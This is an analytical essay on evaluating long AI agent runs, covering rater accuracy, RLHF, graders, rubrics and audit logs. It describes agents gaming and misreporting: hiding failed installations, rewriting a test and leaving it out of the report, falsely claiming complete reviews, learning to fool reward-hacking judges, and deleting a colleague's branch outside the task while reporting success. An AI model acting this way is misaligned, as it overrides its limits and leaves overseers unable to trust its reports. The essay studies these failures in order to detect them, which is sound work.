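A simple calculation, which is a model and not a measurement, shows what happens when long runs make raters less accurate. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. This limit is the same for a two-second clip and a two-day run. If a rater chooses wrongly with probability *e*, equally often in each direction, a comparison carries 1 − *H*(*e*) bits, where

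*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

| Rater's error rate | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

A rater who is wrong 40% of the time has to make about 18 times as many comparisons as one who is wrong 10% of the time to provide the same amount of information, and each comparison of long runs also takes longer. A rater who compares two clips in four seconds with 10% error provides about 480 bits an hour, while one who spends five hours comparing two coding transcripts with 40% error provides about one bit every 170 hours.

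This exaggerates the disadvantage of long runs in one respect. Only a complete run shows whether the agent finished the task, so a bit of information about a complete run can be more useful than a bit about a fragment. An error rate of 40% may also be too high for simple verdicts. In *AgentRewardBench*, reviewers agreed in 89% of cases about whether a web agent had succeeded, which implies that each was wrong about 6% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and more often if they tended to make the same mistakes.

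### Errors that more labels don't remove

Suppose a careful, honest run is better than a careless run that ends with a confident report. If raters make random errors 40% of the time, they prefer the honest run in 60% of comparisons. After 10,000 comparisons, the developers know this figure to within about one percentage point, and the reward model correctly scores the honest run higher.

Suppose instead that the confident report sways the raters, so that the careless run wins 60% of the time. Another 10,000 comparisons would measure this just as precisely, and the reward model would score the careless run higher. With only 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, and the developers might still doubt the result. More labels would make them more confident in the wrong result. Adding raters doesn't help if the same report sways all of them, and their agreement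 would look like a sign of quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which preference data biases a reward model in this way and the trained model's behaviour then drifts.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened, such as a log, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the run that seems better. Ordinary RLHF then rewards how good a run looks to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons. If the behaviour that looks best isn't the best, that behaviour must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes raters overestimate its work by more than they would overestimate the best behaviour. In overjustification, the agent does worse work to stop raters from underestimating it.

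Their two examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. In the first, the agent can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, a trusting rater assumes the agent never tried to install it, so the agent learns to hide failed installations. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message. A trusting rater assumes that no message means success, so the agent can learn to skip the installation. A suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped it, so the agent learns to print a long log that the rater doesn't want to read. What the agent learns therefore depends on the rater's assumptions about what isn't in the log.

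The proof assumes that raters don't know how the agent usually behaves. A rater who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly could correct for what the log left out. Developers could also build the rater's limited view into the reward model. In tests of this idea, the agent chose the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But these tests used a simulated rater with known beliefs, and real developers would have to guess what their raters believe.

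### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the output. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could write and run their own tests.

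The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. None of the training rewards came from their judgements. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements from people who assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests per program.

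| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

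Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely improved. For the Chatbot Arena reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points.

On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was probably the flawed reward rather than the training method.

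The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, evaluators missed the errors in a program that passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but found the error in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%.

Some of the programming result follows from the design, since a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. The Chatbot Arena result is better evidence about ordinary RLHF, because developers do use such feedback. The models were small and are now old, and evaluators might have done better with more time, since three minutes at 240 words a minute is enough to read about a fifth of the passage. But someone who spent half an hour on an average coding transcript would also read about a fifth of it, so the time limit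 isn't unrealistic for reviewing agents' work.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with human raters and long agent runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related result with a model as the judge. Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that predicts what an agent's tools will return, got higher scores by adding assurances of success to its predictions, but the predictions did not become more accurate.

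### Raters who read only the final report

The cheapest way to judge a long run is to read the agent's closing report. In the invented discount-code run, a more honest agent would have mentioned the rewritten test in its report and asked the owner to confirm the intended price. A rater who sees only the two reports may well prefer the original, because it seems to describe a finished job. Training on that preference rewards the agent both for rewriting the test and for leaving that out of the report.

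Omissions like this are common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared their reports with their transcripts. The files in each job were short enough for the models to take in all at once, and a file counted as covered if the agent saw a single line found only in that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs.

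| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 |

If none of the 366 complete reviews admitted to a gap, a rater who approves any report that doesn't admit to one would approve 988 runs, of which 622 (63%) were incomplete. The rater would reject only the 152 runs in which the agent admitted what it had missed, so an agent that had left files unread would be rewarded only if it hid this.

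Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage with fixed rules, but a model classified the reports, so the split between the last three rows is less certain than the total. The study doesn't establish that human feedback caused the behaviour, because developers also train agents with automatic checks.

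Raters who read only an agent's report can also miss actions its user didn't ask for. If the agent deletes files outside its task and doesn't mention the deletion, they won't know to penalize it. If it describes the deletion as a helpful clean-up, they may reward it.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured this blind spot with a simulated customer-support desk. He inserted one fault at a time into correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A model that saw only the request and the reply could not detect these faults. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. A person would have done no better, because the two replies were identical.

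When Mohammadi showed the same model the whole run and told it to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. The runs were only about six steps long and the model knew the correct procedure, so this result does not indicate how well it would do on runs of hundreds of steps. The model also rarely checked the reply against the steps. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some of the replies. The model flagged one of the four promises every time it appeared, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

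### Feedback on individual steps

Step-level feedback avoids having to divide one verdict among many steps. In the best-known example, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked each step of model-written solutions to math problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, reports that this step-level feedback worked significantly better than judging only the final answers. It also concludes that nobody could afford so many labels for each task an agent does. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has human labels for 8,509 actions in 1,000 agent runs, or fewer than nine per run.

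Step-level feedback takes far more time than reading only the closing report, but it adds little for a rater who reads the whole transcript anyway. Reading an average coding run takes two and a half hours, and marking its steps at five seconds each would add about three minutes. If nine in ten steps are sound, each mark carries at most 0.47 bits, so marking a 40-step run could yield up to 19 bits. A single "good" or "bad" for the whole run yields at most one bit and leaves most of what the rater learned unrecorded.

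But the marks on individual steps may be less reliable than the verdict. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators chose the same root-cause step only 40% of the time. An agent's steps can be harder to judge than those in a mathematical solution, which are usually right or wrong on their own. Opening an irrelevant file, for example, might be a waste of time or sensible exploration. Marking steps also doesn't protect against systematic error if the rater believes the agent's justification for each one, as METR's analysis agents tended to do.

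Developers can estimate the value of a step without human labels by restarting the agent after that step several times and counting how often it succeeds. Eight restarts from each step of a 40-step run would take about as much compute as 160 complete runs, since the average restart is half as long as the original run. They would also produce 320 new results to judge, so the method needs an automatic test of success. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes such estimates as unreliable, and as infeasible for complex, long tasks.

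### A theoretical case for whole-run feedback

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that whole-run feedback loses less information than it appears to. A shopper could work out the price of each item from receipts that show only the totals, given enough receipts and enough variety in the baskets. Similarly, an algorithm can look for the step scores that best fit the totals of many runs, and developers can then use those scores as if people had labelled every step.

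The paper proves a limit on the error when developers use these scores to estimate how well a new version of the agent will do. Leaving out constant factors, the limit is

√(*H*³ × *C* × log(*N*/*δ*) / *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps in a run, *n* is the number of runs with a score, *N* is the number of scoring rules under consideration, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit fails. *C* measures coverage. It is large if the new agent often does things that were rare in the scored runs.

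Jia and colleagues conclude that whole-run feedback is no harder to learn from than step-level feedback, apart from factors like *H*³, where *H* is the number of steps in a run. With a factor of *H*³, developers would need 1,000 times as many scored runs to keep the same guarantee for runs ten times as long. This is a worst case, so the real number could be much lower.

The result also depends on four conditions:

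- **Coverage.** The scored runs must include the situations and actions that the new agent will meet, and include them often enough.
- **Shared states.** The current state must contain everything that affects what happens next. Different runs can then pass through the same state, as different games of chess can reach the same position.
- **A correct candidate.** The true scoring rule must be among the ones the algorithm considers.
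- **Faithful labels.** Each score must be the true total for the run. If people compare runs instead, their choices must follow the same preference formula that Christiano and colleagues used.

Language-model agents fit the second condition badly. Their state is normally the entire text so far, which two long runs almost never share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then has to apply to whole runs, which is a much stricter requirement. Suppose a new version of an agent is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a certain run. The new version is then about 45 times as likely to produce the whole run if it has 40 steps, and about a trillion times as likely if it has 290. The old agent would almost never have produced the longer run, so the scored data would be unlikely to include it. A reward model that recognises similar situations in different transcripts may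 do better than this suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The fourth condition fails whenever a report misleads the rater. If reports mislead raters in the same way every time, collecting more verdicts won't correct the error. The theorem therefore answers the objection that one verdict can't be divided among many steps, at least under its conditions, but not the objection that the verdicts may be consistently wrong.

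The same paper advises that developers who estimate step values by restarting the agent should reward a step for how much it changes the expected result. Rewarding the expected result itself can produce a worse agent, because a useless step taken when success is already likely would still earn a high score.

### How developers review training runs

Developers can also read the runs that an agent produces during training to find out what the training rewards. System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, describe some of this work. Anthropic's system cards include a review of training data as part of the main evidence about a model's behaviour. One card also has a section on reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) and on agents that go beyond what they were asked to do. Another covers automatic monitoring of how Anthropic's own staff use the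 model.

Developers also check for misleading reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models give scores for false claims of completion, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

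People could read only a tiny part of the training data. If training produced a million runs as long as the average coding run, one person would need about 1,400 years of full-time work to read them. A random sample of 100 runs would probably miss a behaviour that occurs in one of every 1,000 runs, even though training could have rewarded it 1,000 times.

Models therefore have to do most of the reading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, raises two concerns about relying on them. First, monitoring an agent's written reasoning misses any reasoning the agent doesn't write down, though a human reader would miss it too. Second, the evaluating models come mostly from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

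Models that read transcripts can also affect training while it is under way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes instructions for a model judge that rates each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. The judge must assess what the response does and not trust the model's own comments or explanations, which guards against the mistake of reading only the closing report. But if developers lower the reward whenever the judge flags a response, the judge becomes another rater that the model can learn to mislead. Developers would then need some human reviews that never influence the reward, to tell whether the bad behaviour has stopped or the judge has only stopped detecting it.

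## Grading the product or its parts instead of the whole run

Reviewers can skip most of a long transcript by judging only what the agent produced, or by dividing the work into pieces that each take a few minutes to judge. Researchers at OpenAI have tried both. They had professionals compare finished documents, split the replication of a research paper into hundreds of pass-or-fail items, and used people's judgements of short passages to train a model to summarise novels.

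### Hundreds of small items

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of each of 20 machine-learning papers with code written from scratch. An agent submits its code and a script that should regenerate the results. The researchers run the script on a fresh machine, to separate real results from any the agent typed in, and then grade the submission against a rubric.

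Each rubric is a tree with the whole replication at the top, the paper's main contributions below it, and pass-or-fail items at the lowest level, such as whether the code sorts a certain value into 32 bins. Every part has a weight, and each part above the lowest level is scored as the weighted average of the scores beneath it. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, or about 416 per paper.

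Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. This took several weeks per paper and "many tens of hours" of work. They split the items until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. Even then, grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so the researchers built a model grader. The model receives the paper, one rubric item and the most relevant files, and returns a pass or fail with a reason. The researchers compared its grades with human grades on five attempted replications.

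| Grader | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | Treated as correct | $1,200 |

The human cost estimate is based on 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. That is less than two minutes for each of the 416 items, so the real cost is probably higher.

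Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the grader, which was wrong on about one item in six. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of items, but a tendency to pass code that looks right would not. The grader's F1 was 0.94 on items about whether the results matched the paper, but only 0.72 on items about whether the code was correct. The researchers left testing on submissions designed to fool the grader for later work.

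Most of the human labour in PaperBench went into writing the rubrics. If each took 50 hours, all 20 took 1,000 hours. Grading the 646 runs by hand at 12 hours each would have taken about 7,800. The rubrics were worth writing because agents attempted each paper about 32 times. For a bug that an agent fixes once, a rubric like this would take far longer to write than the transcript would take to read.

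The model grader receives only the submission, so it can't detect whether the agent copied code from a banned source, such as the original authors' code. The researchers therefore searched the agents' logs for banned web addresses, reviewed the matches by hand, and disqualified 10 of the 646 runs. Even a benchmark that grades products needed the logs, although a text search was enough to find the relevant lines.

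PaperBench also has a cheaper version in which nobody runs the code and the grading model judges only whether it looks correct. Grading costs fall to about $10 per submission, but one model's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of the cheaper version and limited agents to an hour per paper to control costs.

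### Experts comparing finished work

Many products have no clear list of correct features. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and property sales. The products include reports, spreadsheets and slides. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. Some may have guessed which came from a person, because the models' products had recognisable traits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

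Patwardhan and colleagues collected three products per task from every model and had three experts grade each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and even at one hour each they would add up to about a year of full-time work. Nearly all of this labour is expert time, and experts have to repeat it for every new model, whereas a PaperBench rubric can be reused.

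The researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's product, 0 if they preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71% between experts and 66% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the automated grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin. The automated grader agreed with experts less about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading, including some that required internet access or programming languages the grader couldn't run.

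The study also shows how much of the time an AI saves can go on checking its work. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes (*H*) to do a task, GPT-5 needed about 4.5 (*M*), and an expert reviewing a product for the first time needed 109 (*R*). Experts preferred GPT-5's product to the human one in 39% of cases (*w*). If a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is

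*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 is about 90 times faster than the expert at producing a document, but the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do the task alone. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts re-examined GPT-5 products that had lost and rated about 3% of them as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Those ratings cover only harm visible in the product, so an agent that damaged other files while writing a good report would not have lost any marks.

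### Judging a book a few paragraphs at a time

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used human judgements to train GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A person needed over 12 hours to read one book and another hour to write a summary, so the researchers divided the task:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarises each passage.
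2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the joined text. This gives about 20 longer summaries.
3. The program joins up to eight of those at a time, and the model summarises them again, until one summary covers the whole book.

At every level, the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level for context. People trained it by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which was made up of other summaries at the higher levels. At the lowest level, each comparison took about two minutes when people compared three summaries of the same passage.

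People made many small judgements, each taking less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. But splitting a book doesn't make it quicker to check in full. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took another 1.5 minutes, so covering all 200 passages would take 13 hours, as long as reading the book. The saving came from judging only a sample of the pieces. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well on whole books as one trained on every part. Sampling works for teaching a skill that every passage requires, but it is a poor way to find a single harmful action in a long run.

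The summaries were plausible but usually much worse than those people wrote. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Wu and colleagues describe several kinds of error that arise because nobody sees the whole book:

- **Missing context.** In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model's summary has him proposing marriage.
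- **Scattered evidence.** Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary can leave out a main theme. Details that become important only later, as in a mystery, can disappear in the same way.
- **Inherited errors.** A mistake in a low-level summary passes into every summary above it. Someone who judges a higher-level summary only against its input will mark it as accurate if it faithfully repeats the mistake.

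People also agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting people consult the original text might have helped, but they couldn't set the task up that way because the models of the time could take in too little text. Current models can read much longer passages, so the text has to be split and recombined in fewer places. METR's analysis agents still read the Hugging Face transcripts in sections, so the same kinds of error could have affected their reports.

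### Rubrics for the run itself

In 2026, several teams applied rubrics to what agents did as well as to what they produced. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model grader for agents that use websites. The grader writes a rubric from the task alone, finds the screenshots most relevant to each item, and gives a process score for how well the agent worked and an outcome score for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division for choosing training runs, because successful runs can contain unintended changes.

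The researchers compared their grader with human labels from their own experts on 140 runs and from outside annotators on 106. They also tested two earlier model graders, WebJudge and the one from WebVoyager.

| | Own experts, 140 runs | Outside annotators, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on outcome (kappa) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Failed runs that it passed | 1% | 8% |
| Successful runs that it failed | 32% | 31% |
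| Failed runs that WebJudge passed | 22% | 40% |
| Failed runs that WebVoyager's grader passed | 45% | 60% |

The outside annotators' labels are the fairer test, because the researchers used the other set to improve the grader. On the outside set, the annotators agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with the grader, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome. For process, their kappa was only 0.36 to 0.45, so dividing a run into rubric items didn't make people agree on how well the agent had worked. The new grader rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of the runs that people consider successful, so developers who used it to select training data would lose many good runs.

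After seeing the grader's verdict on each run, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their own outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the grader had found failures the annotators had missed. Anchoring may also explain some of the changes, since the grader was much stricter than the annotators.

A model wrote the rubric for each task, but designing the grader took an expert three weeks and 32 experiments. Better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the improvement. Early rubrics included requirements that weren't in the task, or took marks off several times for the same mistake. The researchers had to keep the model from seeing the run while it wrote the rubric, so that it wouldn't fit the criteria to what the agent had done.

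Checking rubrics takes labour too. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) has 4,335 rubrics for judging which values an agent acts on, and experts reviewed a sample of 60. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites earlier evidence that graders that use a list of checkpoints agree with people more closely than graders that judge the whole run. Its own method lets a grader decline to mark an item if the record lacks enough evidence.

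Grading the process reveals faults that grading only the result would miss. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect score for their results, and found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them. Not all of these violations matter. One rule forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and breaking it needn't affect the customer. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a run with a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38, because the agent searched irrelevant material for eight turns before it came across the answer. That run wasted time but did no harm, so a reviewer can't tell from a low process score alone which runs to worry about.

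### A deleted branch

Suppose the web shop from the earlier example asks an agent to fix a bug that shows customers the wrong delivery date. The shop's programmers keep their code in a shared repository, where each person works on a separate version called a branch. The agent fixes the bug and tries to upload its work as a branch called "delivery/date-fix". The repository rejects the name because a colleague already has a branch called "delivery". The agent deletes the colleague's branch, which holds two weeks of unfinished work, and uploads its own. It then correctly reports that it has fixed the bug and that every test passes.

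The agent would get full marks on a rubric that covers only the fix. An expert who compared the fix with one from a run that left the colleague's branch alone might find identical code and call it a tie. Training on either judgement would not discourage the agent from deleting the branch.

Splitting the transcript into short pieces might not help either. In the piece with the deletion, the agent would appear to be doing routine tidying by removing a branch whose name was in the way. The branch's owner might appear only in a list the agent opened 15 steps earlier. A summary could accurately read "resolved a naming conflict", and a summary of that summary could omit even this.

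The shop could add a rubric item for whether the agent changed anything outside its task. The item takes a minute to write, but nobody can mark it from the corrected code alone. Rosset and colleagues observe that a rubric can't list every way a task might go wrong, so their grader makes a separate pass over each run to look for unrequested side effects. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a model judge first lists the violations possible in a given task, then chooses which parts of the record and the final state to inspect. For a task in a shared repository, the list would obviously include damage to other people's work.

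A faster way to find this deletion is to compare the repository before and after the run. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a system that saves snapshots from before and after a run and logs every tool call, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's report. A program could compare the two lists of branches in seconds and would find the missing one even if the agent had deleted it through a script. But several people use the repository, and the comparison wouldn't show who deleted the branch or whether they had permission. Someone would have to check the log, which takes minutes.

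Fixed rules can also be more reliable than a model that reads everything. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a model judge received the full transcript and the grading program's code, yet missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a combination of fixed rules and model judges had found. When it was also given the system's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The rules checked the exact details of each tool call. The shop could likewise flag any command that deletes a branch the agent didn't create. However, a rule like this finds only what its author thought of. The 27 violations also don't include any that both methods missed.

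Some harmful acts leave no trace in the product or the final state. If the agent had read customers' addresses or sent a copy of the code elsewhere, the repository would look the same afterwards. *AgentCanary* (2026) therefore records file changes and network traffic alongside the agent's tool calls. For each kind of failure, the table lists the evidence that would normally reveal it with the least effort.

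| Failure | Cheapest sufficient evidence |
|---|---|
| The fix doesn't work or breaks a tested feature | The finished code |
| A report lacks a required section or has the wrong total | The finished report |
| The agent deletes a branch, changes a setting or orders an extra item | The state before and after the run |
| The agent copies a banned solution | The record of actions |
| The agent reads private data or sends it elsewhere | The record of actions, including network traffic |
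| The agent skips a required confirmation but gets the right result | The record of actions |
| The agent claims a check that it never ran | Its report and the record of actions |

Even a reviewer who needs the transcript may not have to read much of it. A search can find a banned web address or a delete command in a transcript of any length. Reading the whole transcript, or having a model read it, is mainly useful for finding failures that nobody thought to search for. If a team checks only the agent's fix, and the agent also deleted a branch, the team probably won't find out until a colleague goes back to that branch.
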